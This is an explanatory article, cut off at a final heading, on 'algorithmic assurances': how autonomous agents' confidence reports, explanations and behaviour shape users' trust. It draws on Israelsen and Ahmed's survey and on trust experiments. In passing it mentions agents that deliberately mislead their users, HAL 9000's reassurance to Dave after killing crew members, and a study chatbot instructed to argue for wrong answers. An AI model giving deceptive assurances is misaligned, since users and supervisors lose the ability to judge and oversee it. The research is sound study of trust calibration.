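# Algorithmic assurances: how autonomous systems inform, reassure and mislead the people who use them

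## What is an assurance?

An assurance is any property or behaviour of an artificial agent that raises or lowers a user's trust in it. Examples include the confidence figure that a diagnostic program prints beside its result, a robot's explanation of why it turned left, and a delivery drone's wobble before it lands. Researchers who study how people work with autonomous machines need the term because a user who delegates work to a machine usually stays responsible for the outcome, and has to decide how far to rely on the machine without seeing its inner workings. An *algorithmic assurance* is an assurance that a designer programs into the agent to calibrate the user's trust, which means matching it to what the agent can do.

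The fullest treatment of the concept is Israelsen and Ahmed's survey, *Dave...I can assure you ...that it's going to be all right* (2019). It gathers techniques from machine learning, robotics, human-computer interaction and online commerce, many of which had been only informally connected to any theory of trust. Engineers who verify and certify systems also use the word "assurance" to mean structured evidence that a system meets its specification. Israelsen and Ahmed call this hard assurance and cover only soft assurance, which is meant to affect the user's trust and behavior.

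### Agents and delegation

Israelsen and Ahmed define an agent as anything artificial that acts on a goal and has at least one of seven capabilities: reasoning, representing knowledge, planning, learning, perceiving, moving, or interacting with others. Israelsen (2017), in *I can assure you [...] that it's going to be all right*, the first version of the survey, gives everyday examples. A bottle-capping machine perceives bottles and moves parts. A virtual assistant interacts with its owner, learns preferences and reasons about what help to offer. The capabilities overlap, and Israelsen concedes that nobody can say exactly where planning ends and reasoning begins. The definition is broad because methods may transfer between agents. A good way to inform the operator of a bottling line might also suit a self-driving car. Every assurance comes from some capability, so an agent that only plans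 will probably need different assurances from one that only perceives.

The user delegates a task to the agent and remains its supervisor. This division of roles answers the objection that transparency would defeat the purpose of autonomy. People build autonomous systems to avoid doing complicated reasoning themselves, and they would have to do it anyway if they could trust a system only after following its inner workings. Israelsen and Ahmed take their reply from Christopher Miller, who in 2014 described autonomy as a relation of delegation. A user who delegates has an "intent frame" made up of goals, plans, constraints and values. The user needs to know whether the agent can carry out the task within that frame, and exactly how the agent does it matters less. *Factorized Machine Self-Confidence for Decision-Making Agents* (2018), a later paper on agents that estimate their own competence,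 defines transparency in the same way.

*Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984), the report of a workshop on people who oversee automated plants and vehicles, had already made the comparison with human staff. It likened the operator to a manager who gives general directives. Subordinates turn these into detailed actions and report their detailed results back in summary. The analogy also shows a limit of the delegation argument, because managers do sometimes ask how a thing was done, especially when a result looks odd. The workshop recommended displays with alternate modes, some close to the details of the task and others summarising it. When a supervisor delegates, the main question is "can it do what I intend?", but "how does it do it?" still matters because the answer may be the supervisor's best evidence of whether the system can do what is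 intended.

### The trust cycle in the escort example

Israelsen and Ahmed illustrate their ideas with one recurring problem. An unmanned ground vehicle leads a small convoy, with an important passenger, through a network of roads. It must evade a hostile pursuer somewhere in the network and leave as fast as it can. Ground sensors cover parts of the network, but they report only intermittently and sometimes give false alarms. At each step the vehicle can go straight on, turn left, turn right, go back or stay where it is. Some routes let it locate the pursuer before it heads for the exit but take much longer, while others lead out quickly but leave the pursuer's position uncertain. A human supervisor watches without detailed knowledge of the vehicle, but can question its actions, make it more aggressive or more conservative, and pass on other intelligence about the pursuer.

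One way to build the vehicle's planner is as a partially observable Markov decision process, a mathematical model of a decision-maker that cannot see the full state of its world. The planner keeps a probability b(s) for every possible state s, which here includes the pursuer's position. After an action a and a sensor reading o it revises those probabilities by Bayes' rule:

b′(s′) ∝ P(o | s′) · Σₛ P(s′ | s, a) · b(s)

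The sum predicts where the pursuer will be one step later, using the planner's assumptions about how pursuers move. The factor in front of it weights each new position by the probability of getting the reading if the pursuer were there, allowing for false alarms. A policy then maps the revised probabilities to an action. Real planners only approximate the ideal policy, which maximises average utility, where utility rewards a quick exit and penalises capture.

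The agent here is the planner and the software that fuses the sensor data. *Trust*, in a definition Israelsen and Ahmed adapt from management research, is a psychological state in which a person willingly depends on someone or something after considering its characteristics. The supervisor's trust is a willingness to rely on the planning and fusion algorithms when the passenger's safety is at stake. *Trust-related behaviour* is what a user does because of trust or the lack of it. The supervisor may approve the planner's actions, reject them, or use other sources to correct the fused picture of the pursuer's position. In other settings, users show trust through the tasks they assign, or a lack of it by ordering a new plan or by switching the autonomy off and steering by hand. The assurances include a stated probability of escape, a report that the sensors have registered something unexpected,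 and an explanation of a turn.

These elements form a loop. Suppose the vehicle displays an escape probability of 0.8 for a route the supervisor doubted. The figure raises the supervisor's trust, and the supervisor approves the route. Once the convoy sets off, the supervisor can see whether the pursuer turns up where the planner predicted, whether the vehicle hesitates at junctions, and whether everyone gets out. Each observation is also an assurance and shifts the supervisor's trust before the next decision. Sheridan and Hennessy had described the supervisor's side of such a loop in five steps: plan, instruct the computer, monitor it, intervene where necessary, and learn from the experience. The supervisor makes small adjustments almost at once within the monitoring step, but applies lessons to planning only at long intervals.

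In the 2017 version, Israelsen insists that assurances affect behaviour only through trust. He departs from a model of online commerce in which a vendor's measures could also affect the customer's behaviour directly. He argues that no change in trust can force a user to act, and that a model of people working with machines should not treat the human as a puppet. Behaviour is also weak evidence of trust. Parasuraman and Riley, in a 1997 paper on how people use automation, list mental workload and risk alongside trust as influences on use, so a supervisor may approve a route because there is no time to look at another.

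The loop can also run short of evidence, because a supervisor who takes over at every junction learns little about how the planner would have done and has few chances to revise a low opinion of it. Sheridan and Hennessy expected trust to become more appropriate with time, provided the system gives reasonable feedback.

### What trust is made of

A designer who wants to affect trust has to know which part of it to aim at. Israelsen and Ahmed borrow their answer from McKnight and Chervany (2000), in *What is Trust?*, who looked through about eighty books and articles from psychology, sociology, management and neighbouring fields, and found sixty-five that defined trust, in ways that hardly agreed. They sorted the definitions into four connected components:

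- *Disposition to trust* is a general tendency to depend on others, whoever they are. It matters most in novel situations, where the user has little else to go on.
- *Institution-based trust* is the belief that conditions favour success. It has two parts. "Structural assurance" is confidence in contracts, laws, guarantees and procedures, and despite its name it is a belief of the user's, with no direct connection to assurances from an agent. *Situational normality* is the belief that things are in their usual order.
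- *Trusting beliefs* concern the other party, and there are four: that it is competent, benevolent, honest in its dealings (integrity) and predictable.
- *Trusting intention* is the readiness to depend on that party in the case at hand.

McKnight and Chervany illustrate the effect of situational normality with an experiment by the sociologist Harold Garfinkel. When a man mentioned having a flat tyre on the way to work, the experimenter asked him what he meant. The man turned hostile, and trust between them broke down, only because the conversation had stopped being normal.

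The components change at different speeds. Disposition forms over years, whereas beliefs and intentions about a particular partner can shift quickly. Israelsen and Ahmed target only competence, predictability and situational normality. In the escort example, a high escape probability suggests that the planner is competent. An explanation of its turns makes the planner more predictable by helping the supervisor foresee the next one. A report of unexpected sensor data bears on situational normality, because it indicates that the mission has left the conditions the planner was built for.

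Experiments with operators give this choice some support. In *Trust in automation. Part II* (1996), Bonnie Muir and Neville Moray had people run a simulated pasteurising plant and found that their ratings of trust in the automation depended mainly on how competent they thought it was. Israelsen adds that, in the same work, operators could come to trust an unreliable system if it was consistent, which suggests that predictability affects trust separately from competence.

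However, the two beliefs that Israelsen and Ahmed drop, benevolence and integrity, are the ones that writers on trust had named most often. Of the 98 mentions of characteristics that McKnight and Chervany counted in their sample of definitions, 38 were of benevolence and 26 of integrity, compared with 20 of competence and 6 of predictability. Dropping the two makes sense for a route planner, which nobody suspects of ill will, but it is less obviously safe for an agent whose statements about itself the user cannot check.

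A model of trust between people may not fit machines. Israelsen cites work by Tripp, McKnight and Lankton, who asked users about Microsoft Access, a recommendation assistant and Facebook. Human-like trust fitted Facebook better, and system-like trust fitted Access better. Israelsen judges the difference negligible for practical design, since "competence" in a person and "functionality" in a database mean nearly the same thing. Israelsen's survey also leaves out distrust, which McKnight and Chervany distinguish from low trust. Distrust comes from wariness and fear, and a person can feel both trust and distrust towards the same thing. A supervisor with no opinion of a new vehicle and one who has been frightened by it may both reject its plan, but the same assurance may not work on both.

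### Misuse, disuse and abuse

Assurances are designed to steer users towards appropriate use. Parasuraman and Riley named the ways use goes wrong.

*Misuse* is relying on automation when one should not. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) cites the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose automated navigation system malfunctioned. The crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. *Disuse* is failing to use automation that would have helped. Lee and See give the example of paper mills where operators rejected automated controllers and so undermined the benefits of installing them.

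Parasuraman and Riley say that false alarms are a common cause of disuse, and that many occur because designers overlook how rare the dangerous condition is. Suppose, in the escort example, that the pursuer passes a given sensor in 2% of the intervals the sensor covers. The sensor detects 95% of those passages and gives a false alarm in 5% of the other intervals. Genuine alarms then occur in 1.9% of all intervals and false ones in 4.9%, so almost three in four alarms are false. A supervisor who learns from experience will soon stop attending to the sensor, even though it is quite good.

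*Abuse* has come to mean something different for agents than it did for automation. Parasuraman and Riley use it for designers and managers automating functions without due regard for the people who must run them, which leaves the operator with whatever the machine does not do. This can promote both misuse and disuse. Israelsen and Ahmed use the word for a decision to deploy an agent in an unsuitable context, and Israelsen gives the example of a quadcopter under water. An assurance to the operator can do little about abuse in the original sense, because designers or managers have already made the mistake. Misuse, disuse and abuse all describe conduct, so Israelsen and Ahmed hold that designers should calibrate what users do, not only how much trust they report.

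### Where the term comes from

Israelsen and Ahmed tentatively credit Sheridan and Hennessy's 1984 workshop report with the earliest use of "assurance" for this kind of feedback. The part of that report on trust doesn't use the word, but it contains the idea that operators act on the trustworthiness they perceive, whether or not the perception is accurate. Muir turned such observations into a model of human trust in machines, which she published in 1994 and tested with Moray two years later. Researchers studying online commerce developed similar terms. *What Trust Means in E-Commerce Customer Relationships* (McKnight and Chervany, 2001) connected its components of trust with what customers do and used the term "web vendor interventions". In 2003, Corritore, Kracher and Wiedenbeck used "trust cues" for the features of a website that affect how far customers trust it. Lee and See's model in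 *Trust in automation* included the influence of "display characteristics". Lillard and colleagues, a Boulder group that included Ahmed, gave a formal definition of assurances for autonomous systems in 2015, and Israelsen widened it two years later to cover agents in general and all of McKnight and Chervany's model.

### Assurances that lower trust, and assurances that are false

The University of Colorado Boulder group's project page, *User-Adaptive Assurances for Enhancing Trust*, argued that designers should build the loop between user and agent to foster trust. The later definition is neutral. Although "assurance" is close to "reassurance" in ordinary English, an assurance in this sense may lower trust, and a useful one often does. In the escort example, if the sensors are registering things that the planner's model cannot account for, the supervisor should rely on the planner less, and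 a report that brings this about is useful. Israelsen and Ahmed apply the term even to plain misbehaviour. They classify the conduct of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's imaginary robot, which sets out to conquer the world to make more paper clips, as an assurance that reduces trust.

The definition also does not require an assurance to be true, only to affect trust. Suppose the planner assumes that the pursuer wanders at random, but the pursuer actually heads for the exits. Every escape probability the planner computes will reflect that error. A displayed figure of 0.9 will still raise the supervisor's trust, so it is as much an assurance as a correct figure would be. An accurate display that no user notices or believes, however, does not change trust. Sheridan and Hennessy describe how operators who do not realize that their trust is warranted spend their time checking low-level functions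 that need no checking.

The definition also covers assurances that a designer intends to be deceptive. Israelsen mentions the possibility of agents that purposefully mislead their users, and adds that an agent whose designer gave no thought to its effect on users can be "unwittingly malicious". Sheridan and Hennessy had earlier distinguished an operator's judgement of a system's performance from the operator's judgement of the system's reports on that performance. The second judgement is partly about honesty, which McKnight and Chervany place under integrity, outside the three targets that Israelsen and Ahmed chose. The survey's title quotes HAL 9000, the computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which has already killed members of its crew when it tells the astronaut Dave that everything is going to be all right again. That statement is an assurance under the definition, whether Dave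 believes it or trusts HAL even less after hearing it.

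## How are assurances classified?

The two versions of Israelsen and Ahmed's survey classify assurances differently. The 2017 version sorts research on assurances into four quadrants, by whether a designer meant the assurance to affect trust and whether the researchers measured its effect on people. The published 2019 version covers only designed assurances and arranges them in seven classes, from those an agent could not work without to those a designer could remove without changing anything else the agent does. It also lists several minor axes, such as the capability an assurance comes from and the part of trust it targets.

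### Four quadrants of research

While collecting literature for the 2017 version, Israelsen found two groups of researchers. One group treated trust formally, using a model of human trust and collecting data from users to measure how an assurance affected that trust. A much larger group treated trust informally, referring to it or to a related idea such as interpretability without checking how their assurances affected users. He then also divided the literature by the kind of assurance. An *explicit* assurance is designed to affect trust, and an *implicit* assurance affects trust without being designed to. Together, the two divisions give four quadrants.

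Quadrant I contains formal research on implicit assurances. Muir and Moray's experiments with the pasteurising plant belong here because the operators judged the automation by how its pumps performed. An experiment by Desai and colleagues, in which people searched a building for victims with a robot's help, also belongs here. The researchers varied the robot's reliability during the search and measured trust by how long people left the robot in each level of autonomy.

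Quadrant II contains explicit assurances that researchers tested on users. Chadalavada and colleagues had a robot project its intended path onto the floor, and participants rated it as more predictable, reliable and transparent than when it projected nothing. Quadrant III contains explicit assurances that nobody tested on users, such as Swartout's XPLAIN, a method for an expert system to describe what it did and why. The work in Quadrant IV does not discuss trust, and only a reader who knows the theory would see the connection. One example is safe learning, the study of how to stop a machine from doing harm while it learns.

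Israelsen's main criticism is of the research in Quadrant III, which reflects what engineers *think* they should explain to users. He found no experiments in it that measured changes in trust. His stated goal is a sufficient set of assurances that researchers have both designed and verified by experiment. He places that goal in Quadrant III, but by his own definitions it belongs in Quadrant II.

The quadrants classify assurances by how researchers have studied them, so an assurance's quadrant can change. XPLAIN would move to Quadrant II once someone measured its effect on users' trust, even if the program stayed the same. The scheme is therefore useful for finding untested ideas, but it gives little help to an engineer deciding what to build.

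### The designer's intent

Whether an assurance is explicit or implicit depends on why the designers included the feature, which Israelsen illustrates with HAL's red eye. If HAL's designers chose a round red sensor because it was cheap, and users found it suspicious and trusted HAL less, the eye would be an implicit assurance, a side effect of a decision about cost. The same sensor would be an explicit assurance if the designers chose it because studies had found that people trust advanced agents more easily with red sensors than with green ones of similar shape.

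Assurances are explicit if the designer intended them as assurances and implicit if not, whether they take the form of words, behaviour or appearance. A gesture is therefore explicit if an engineer programmed it to show where a robot is about to go. Text that a programmer left on the screen after debugging is an implicit assurance if a supervisor takes it as a sign of trouble.

Israelsen points out that to a user all assurances are the same, and that participants in the experiments he reviewed did not know which features the researchers had designed. A user may therefore attend to the wrong ones. In the escort example, the supervisor might notice rust holes and loose panels and discount an excellent report on the planner's competence. Engineers tend to overlook such things because rust does not affect a planner. Even a missing display can affect trust. If the vehicle reports no uncertainty,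 one supervisor may conclude that it is perfectly confident, while another, who has seen earlier plans fail, may assume that this one is flawed too. Designed assurances can also interfere with each other. Israelsen and Ahmed, in a revision of November 2017, give the example of an aircraft cockpit in which several alarms sound and flash at once.

Intent can also be hard to establish. Engineers make machines reliable on purpose, so one could call reliability an explicit assurance. Israelsen concedes this and says he classified assurances by the intent of the researcher who did the work. But the researcher who studies a machine often didn't design it, and the designer may have had different aims.

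### Level of integration

The November 2017 revision still used the quadrants. In the published survey, Israelsen and Ahmed replaced them with a scale called *level of integration*, the extent to which the agent's core function depends on the assurance. An assurance is *integral* if the agent works much worse without it, and *supplemental* if removing it doesn't affect the agent's performance. The scale is continuous. An agent can have many assurances at different points on the scale, but each assurance has only one position.

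An integral assurance is part of how the agent works, so it has to be included early in the design. If the escort vehicle is to earn trust by avoiding danger, its planner needs a cautious policy, and the choice of utility function, training method and data all depend on that. Adding the caution later would mean rebuilding much of the planner, whereas a speed display can be added at the end.

Supplemental assurances can only encourage proper use, because their effect depends on what the user does with them. Suppose a supervisor notices 80% of warnings, understands 80% of those noticed, and acts on 80% of those understood. Only about half of the warnings then change what happens (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.51). An integral assurance, such as a cautious policy, keeps the vehicle out of danger even when nobody is watching. Israelsen and Ahmed warn that problems arise when designers expect a supplemental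 assurance to have the same effect as an integral one.

The advantage of integral assurances is clearer for the agent's behaviour than for the user's trust. For example, a supervisor may mistake a careful detour for a fault and take control. Israelsen and Ahmed accept that no assurance can guarantee that a user will behave appropriately, and say only that designers of integral assurances try to get as close to a guarantee as they can.

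### The seven classes

*Value alignment* is at the integral end of the scale. It means making the agent's goals match those of its user. Let U_H(a, s) be the value to the user of action a in situation s, and let U_A(a, s) be the score the agent gives it. The agent picks the action with the highest score, and ideally this is also the best action for the user in every situation:

a* = arg max U_A(a, s) = arg max U_H(a, s)

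In practice the two functions can be close but not identical. If they never differ by more than ε, the agent's choice is at most 2ε worse for the user than the best action, because the agent may overrate its own choice by ε and underrate the best one by ε. For example, if the escort vehicle scores routes out of 100 and its scores are never more than 5 points off, the route it chooses is at most 10 points worse for the supervisor than the best route.

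Aligned behaviour affects trust directly, since an agent that does what its user would want looks predictable and competent. Most methods in this class come from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, for example, treat the designer's written reward as imperfect evidence of what the designer wants, so that the agent allows for other interpretations in new situations. Other methods limit the risks an agent takes while learning, or detect that conditions have drifted from those it was trained in. In the escort example, a supervisor who knows older vehicles sees that a new one, which learned its policy by safe reinforcement learning, handles dangerous situations better than the older ones did.

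With *interpretable models and processes*, the user can read the model that the agent actually uses. A user who understands the model can work out what the agent treats as normal and how it will respond to other situations, so this class can affect all three of the survey's targets: competence, predictability and situational normality. The user can also decide when to inspect the model, whereas they can judge value alignment only from the agent's behaviour. After an unexpected turn, the escort supervisor consults the vehicle's decision tree and finds that the vehicle was not equipped for the move the supervisor thought best.

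The most readable format depends on the purpose. Huysmans and colleagues compared decision tables, decision trees and sets of rules, and found that tables and trees were generally easier to interpret. They work better for questions about one case, such as how a model classifies a particular applicant, than for questions about a general pattern, such as whether applicants with high incomes are more likely to succeed. Israelsen and Ahmed say that interpretable models do not always perform worse than opaque ones. Their main drawback is the labour they require, because engineers often have to craft such a model for one task and cannot easily transfer it to another. A user may also understand only part of the model and draw the wrong conclusion from it.

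*Human-like behaviour* draws on the ways people judge each other. A robot arm can be more predictable if it moves so that onlookers easily guess its goal, which researchers call legible motion. A robot that backs slowly away from an unfamiliar object suggests competence. A self-driving car that slows down beside a strange scene, as a curious driver would, signals that the situation is not normal. Such actions may be less efficient than the best available, but people learn something from them. In the escort example, the supervisor expects the vehicle to take path A. The vehicle moves towards A before taking path B, and the supervisor infers that it would have taken A if it could. The survey seems to place this gesture too near the integral end by its own test, because the vehicle would get through the network just as well without it.

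Removing the fourth class, *user interaction*, may do much more harm. In this class, the user supplies part of the agent's perception or planning and learns what the agent can do by working with it. Sweet and Ahmed built a system called "Cops and Robots" in which a robot searches a building for moving targets while a person watches security cameras. The person can type remarks such as "Nothing in the street", which the robot combines with its sensor data using Bayesian methods, but the robot can also search without them.

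Other agents decide when to ask a person for help. Kaupp and Makarenko's navigation robot asks its operator a question when the value of the answer exceeds a threshold, which the researchers set through trials with people. The value of an answer is the expected utility of the best action after hearing it, minus that of the best action now. Suppose the pursuer is guarding one of the escort vehicle's two exits, and escape is worth 100 and capture 0. If either exit is equally likely to be guarded, the vehicle can expect 50 without help and 100 with a reliable answer, so the answer is worth 50. If the vehicle is already 95% sure which exit is free, the answer is worth only 5. If interrupting the supervisor reduces utility by 10, the vehicle should ask in the first case but not in the second.

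In Israelsen and Ahmed's version of the escort example, the supervisor gives the vehicle the pursuer's best known location, which the vehicle could not have found on its own, and trusts the vehicle more as a result. That extra trust is appropriate only if the vehicle uses the information well, since people may also like a plan more simply because they contributed to it.

*Self-assessment* is the first class on the scale in which designers can separate the assurance from the agent's core. Israelsen and Ahmed compare it to a subordinate telling her supervisor what she can do, what she would need for the task, and what might result. Some methods estimate the agent's uncertainty. Because image classifiers can fail without warning, Zhang and colleagues trained a model on a classifier's past errors to predict its errors on new images. Machine self-confidence, an agent's estimate of its own ability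 to complete a task, is also a form of self-assessment. Other methods explain a complicated model in simpler terms. Before the escort vehicle sets off, it compares the road network with others it has encountered and reports high confidence that its planning algorithm will find a good solution.

*Information visualization* presents the output of the agent's models in a form that is easier for the user to judge. It mostly concerns results or expected results, whereas self-assessment describes the agent's abilities. A common technique is dimensionality reduction, which compresses many variables into two or three that a person can understand on a plot. Hutchins and colleagues proposed a "trust annunciator panel", whose indicators show how uncertainty in the sensors and the planner affects a mission. With such a panel, a supervisor can see that the sensors' uncertainty will matter little to the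 escort in the current weather, which would take a long time to learn from experience.

*User assessment* is at the supplemental end. The agent does little or no processing and leaves users to draw their own conclusions from raw readings or from its performance. A pump's flow rate is an assurance only if the operator has some idea of what the pump normally does. Israelsen and Ahmed list four assumptions behind this approach: users can form a good enough mental model of the agent, they are similar enough to draw the same inferences, no other information drowns out the reading, and common cognitive biases do not distort it. These assumptions are safer for trained military or factory staff than for buyers of consumer products. The escort supervisor, for example, sees a high speed on the speedometer while the vehicle stays in the same place on the map, remembers from training that this usually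 means it is spinning its wheels or has run aground on its underside, and sends help.

The two ends of the scale are hard to reconcile with the claim that it covers only designed assurances. In 2017, Israelsen put safe learning and the reliability of machines in the implicit quadrants. In 2019, safe learning appears under value alignment and reliability under user assessment, although the engineers' intentions had not changed. The seven classes make more sense as a catalogue of techniques that a designer *could* use as assurances, whatever their inventors intended.

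### The other axes

The first of the survey's minor axes pairs a *source capability* with a *target trust dimension*. A report on how good a plan is would be a "planning-competence" assurance, and legible motion would be a "motion-predictability" one. Seven capabilities and three trust dimensions make 21 possible pairs, and Israelsen and Ahmed suggest that researchers look for pairs that existing work doesn't cover. They ask, for example, whether anyone has found a satisfactory way for a learning agent to tell its user that conditions are no longer normal. They also admit that the capabilities overlap with one another, as do the dimensions of trust.

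An assurance can also be *component* or *composite*, terms the survey defines in two ways. Under the first definition, a component assurance links one capability to one dimension of trust, while a composite assurance links several capabilities to one dimension. Under the second, a component assurance can target several dimensions, and a composite assurance combines several component ones. The survey's main example is a proposal to merge five measures of a planner's self-confidence into one number between −1 and 1, so that a novice can read it quickly.

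Merging the measures into one figure is difficult to do well. If four measures stand at 0.9 and the fifth at −1, their average is 0.52, which looks reasonable even though one part of the agent has failed completely. Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations*, call the summary figure largely notional and suggest listing the measures side by side or reporting the lowest. They also show that the measures depend on each other unequally, since a prediction of the outcome is only as good as the plan behind it, but the rating of the planning algorithm does not depend on the prediction. In one simulated delivery task, the planner had not finished computing its policy, and the outcome measure fell to −1. That figure was correct, but a user who saw it alone could have blamed a difficult road network instead of the unfinished policy.

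A *telling* assurance is the same for every user, while a *tutoring* assurance adapts to the user's experience and other traits, and helps the user learn to trust appropriately over time. In 2019, Israelsen and Ahmed knew of no research on tutoring assurances for trust.

*Mode of expression* has two parts. The medium is the sense the assurance reaches, such as sight or hearing, and the method is the form it takes, such as a plot or a sentence. A designer can show a plot on a screen or have the agent describe it aloud to a blind user. A warning bell is a poor choice in a factory where workers wear earplugs.

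The last axis, *information source*, refers to what shapes the assurance, which need not be the data that the agent reports. The source may be live observation of the user's behavior, or general findings from cognitive science that the designer applied in advance.

### One assurance on every axis

Suppose the escort vehicle simulates its plan 1,000 times before departure. The convoy escapes in 800 of them, and the vehicle displays an escape probability of 0.8 on the supervisor's screen.

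| Axis | Displayed escape probability |
|---|---|
| Intent | Explicit: the designer put it there to help the supervisor judge the plan |
| Level of integration | Supplemental, in the self-assessment class |
| Source capability | Planning, with help from knowledge representation (the estimate of the pursuer's position) |
| Target trust dimension | Competence |
| Component or composite | Composite by the survey's first definition, component by its second |
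| Telling or tutoring | Telling: every supervisor sees the same figure |
| Mode of expression | Sight (medium), a number (method) |
| Information source | General knowledge of how people read probabilities |

The figure can be classified as either component or composite because it draws on two capabilities but does not combine two separate assurances. The supervisor never sees the vehicle's estimate of the pursuer's position, so that estimate is not an assurance in its own right.

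Some of the other entries depend on details that the supervisor could not see. The figure would be implicit if an engineer had left it on the screen after testing. Its level of integration depends on how the vehicle computes it. Here the vehicle uses separate simulations, so the designer could delete the calculation without changing the route. But if the planner's utility is 1 for escape and 0 for capture, its expected utility is the escape probability. The planner cannot choose a route without calculating it, so the designer could remove only the display. The figure also comes close to information visualization, because it reports an expected result.

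The axes are not independent either. Suppose the vehicle detected that a supervisor rejected every plan rated below 0.9, and began to show that supervisor how past plans rated 0.8 had turned out. The assurance would change from telling to tutoring, and its information source would become the supervisor's behaviour.

### Confidence reports, explanations and guarantees

Confidence reports fit the seven classes best. Most are self-assessments, and some are visualizations because they show the agent's uncertainty as a picture. They fit less well when the agent also acts on its estimate. Kahn and colleagues built a vehicle that estimates its probability of collision and the uncertainty of that estimate, and slows down when the risk is high. Israelsen and Ahmed discuss this work under both value alignment and self-assessment. The vehicle's slowing down is an integral assurance, while a display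 of the same probability would be supplemental, so one calculation can support two assurances at opposite ends of the scale.

Explanations appear in several classes. Israelsen and Ahmed distinguish an interpretable model, which a user can read directly, from an explanation produced afterwards, which may not describe the process the agent used. They put the interpretable model in the second class and the later explanation under self-assessment. Explanations also appear under human-like behaviour, where an agent may repair a user's trust by accounting for its actions as a person would. Value alignment includes a robot by Raman and colleagues that explains which of a user's instructions it cannot satisfy.

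Explanations do not fit well under self-assessment, because an agent can explain a turn without assessing whether it can finish the journey. Israelsen and colleagues separate the two in their later paper. Explanation methods usually assume that the agent can do its task and try to justify its steps. Competency self-assessment takes the decision process as given and estimates whether it is good enough for the task, without explaining any single decision. In the escort example, a user would need an explanation to learn why the agent turned left, and a confidence report to learn whether it is likely to get out. Putting both in one class gives a designer little help in choosing between them.

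Guarantees have no class of their own. Israelsen and Ahmed discuss them under value alignment, where their main example is the work of Raman and colleagues. In that work, a user states a task in structured everyday language, and if the instructions are consistent, the software builds a controller that provably follows them. This assurance is integral because the proof depends on how the software builds the controller. But guarantees fit only loosely under value alignment, since a controller can satisfy instructions that leave out something the user cares about. For example, if the supervisor asks for an exit within twenty minutes and forgets to mention the pursuer, a vehicle that drives past the pursuer still satisfies the guarantee.

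A guarantee is also a statement to the user, and that statement is supplemental because engineers can verify a finished controller and announce the result without altering the controller. Israelsen and colleagues note that formal methods can give yes-or-no guarantees in deterministic settings, but that engineers often have to relax them when chance plays a part. The pursuer in the escort example moves unpredictably, so engineers could honestly guarantee at most that the probability of escape will stay above some threshold. To the supervisor, this guarantee would look much like the displayed escape probability, which is classified as self-assessment.

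## How can one tell whether an assurance worked?

An assurance has worked if users rely on the agent more when they should and less when they should not. Researchers look for this effect by asking users about their trust in questionnaires and by observing their behaviour, such as how often they accept the agent's advice or take manual control. The two measures often disagree, and neither shows on its own whether the agent deserved the trust.

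### What people report and what they do

Scores on trust questionnaires change with the quality of a system. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of ways to measure competent use of generative AI, describes how McGrath and colleagues tested a twelve-item trust scale and a three-item short form on current AI applications. Scores on both changed when the researchers made a system more or less trustworthy. The short form also predicted people's intention to rely on the system, but that intention was itself only reported on a questionnaire.

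Self-reported trust is less closely linked to actual use. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found a correlation of 0.425 between participants' answers on a trust scale and how often they agreed with the AI, so the answers accounted for about 18% of the variation in agreement. It also reports negative correlations, from −0.17 to −0.35, within its three explanation conditions. These are hard to reconcile with the positive overall figure, so neither result is strong evidence. General attitudes may be even less informative. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites earlier work in which a person's propensity to trust did not predict reliance on AI assistance.

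The gap arises partly because people compare the agent with themselves. *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (Visser, Peters and colleagues, 2023) cites a 1994 study by Lee and Moray in which operators did not use automation they trusted less than their own ability. A supervisor who rates the escort vehicle 5 out of 7 may therefore use it if she would rate herself 3, but drive manually if she would rate herself 6.

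Israelsen and Ahmed base their case for measuring behaviour partly on *The Role of Trust in Automation Reliance*, a 2003 paper by Dzindolet and colleagues. Students used an automated aid to help them decide whether pictures of terrain contained a camouflaged soldier. In Israelsen and Ahmed's summary, feedback about the aid's performance tended to raise participants' reported trust, but their behaviour did not match their reports. A designer who saw only the questionnaires would have thought the feedback worked.

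Israelsen and Ahmed conclude that designers should calibrate how users behave rather than how much trust they feel. Researchers can observe behaviour directly, but they can only infer trust, and people rate it inconsistently. Two supervisors may also feel different levels of trust and still act the same way.

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, measured both. In their first experiment, 123 students answered 30 questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts. Each student then discussed five of the questions with a chatbot and gave a new answer after each conversation. In the first four conversations, the chatbot argued for the correct answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the group. The students learned the correct answer after each of these conversations. In the fifth, the chatbot always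 argued against the student's original answer.

| Chatbot's record in the first four conversations | Students' rating of how likely they were to follow its advice (1–7) | Students who adopted its answer in the fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 4.1 | 95% |
| Right half the time | 3.9 | 80% |
| Always wrong | 2.5 | 61% |

Both measures put the three chatbots in the same order, but a low rating did not stop most students from following the advice. The questionnaire also recorded how students explained the third chatbot's errors, which their behaviour could not show. They knew it was often wrong, but thought it about equally likely that it was making mistakes (5.7 out of 7) and that someone had told it to mislead them (5.9). The researchers had in fact instructed it to argue for wrong answers.

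### When behaviour has other causes

The 61% doesn't measure trust alone either. The fifth question was one the student had felt unsure about, with confidence averaging 21%, compared with 91% for the earlier questions. Jones and colleagues estimate that about 40% of students would have switched answers by chance. In the fourth conversation, the chatbot that was always wrong had persuaded only 35% of the students it disagreed with. The rise to 61% can hardly reflect growing trust, because the chatbot had just been wrong again. More students probably followed it because they were less sure of their own answers.

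Social factors can also lead people to rely on a source they trust less. Students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) said they doubted AI answers because of hallucinations, shallow reasoning and weak mathematics. They still relied heavily on AI because it was socially easier to use, and social barriers kept them from human experts they trusted more. In the escort example, workload or habit can also lead a supervisor to approve a route she has barely looked at.

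*Personalized to Persuade* (2026) tested whether a chatbot's warmth and its attention to the user's context affected reliance by changing trust. Of the kinds of trust it measured, only trust in the chatbot's competence predicted participants' final decisions, with a modest standardised coefficient of 0.209. The study found no evidence that warmth or attention to context affected reliance through trust. This result does not support Israelsen's claim that assurances affect behaviour only through trust, but it does not refute the claim either, since a small effect is easy to miss.

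Israelsen and Ahmed are right about the goal, because the passenger's safety depends on what the supervisor does. But observing her behaviour does not explain it. Better evidence of the planner's competence may help if she rejects good plans because she distrusts it, but more information could make things worse if she rejects them because she has no time to read them. Designers therefore still need questionnaires and interviews to find out why an assurance failed.

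### Counting misuse and disuse
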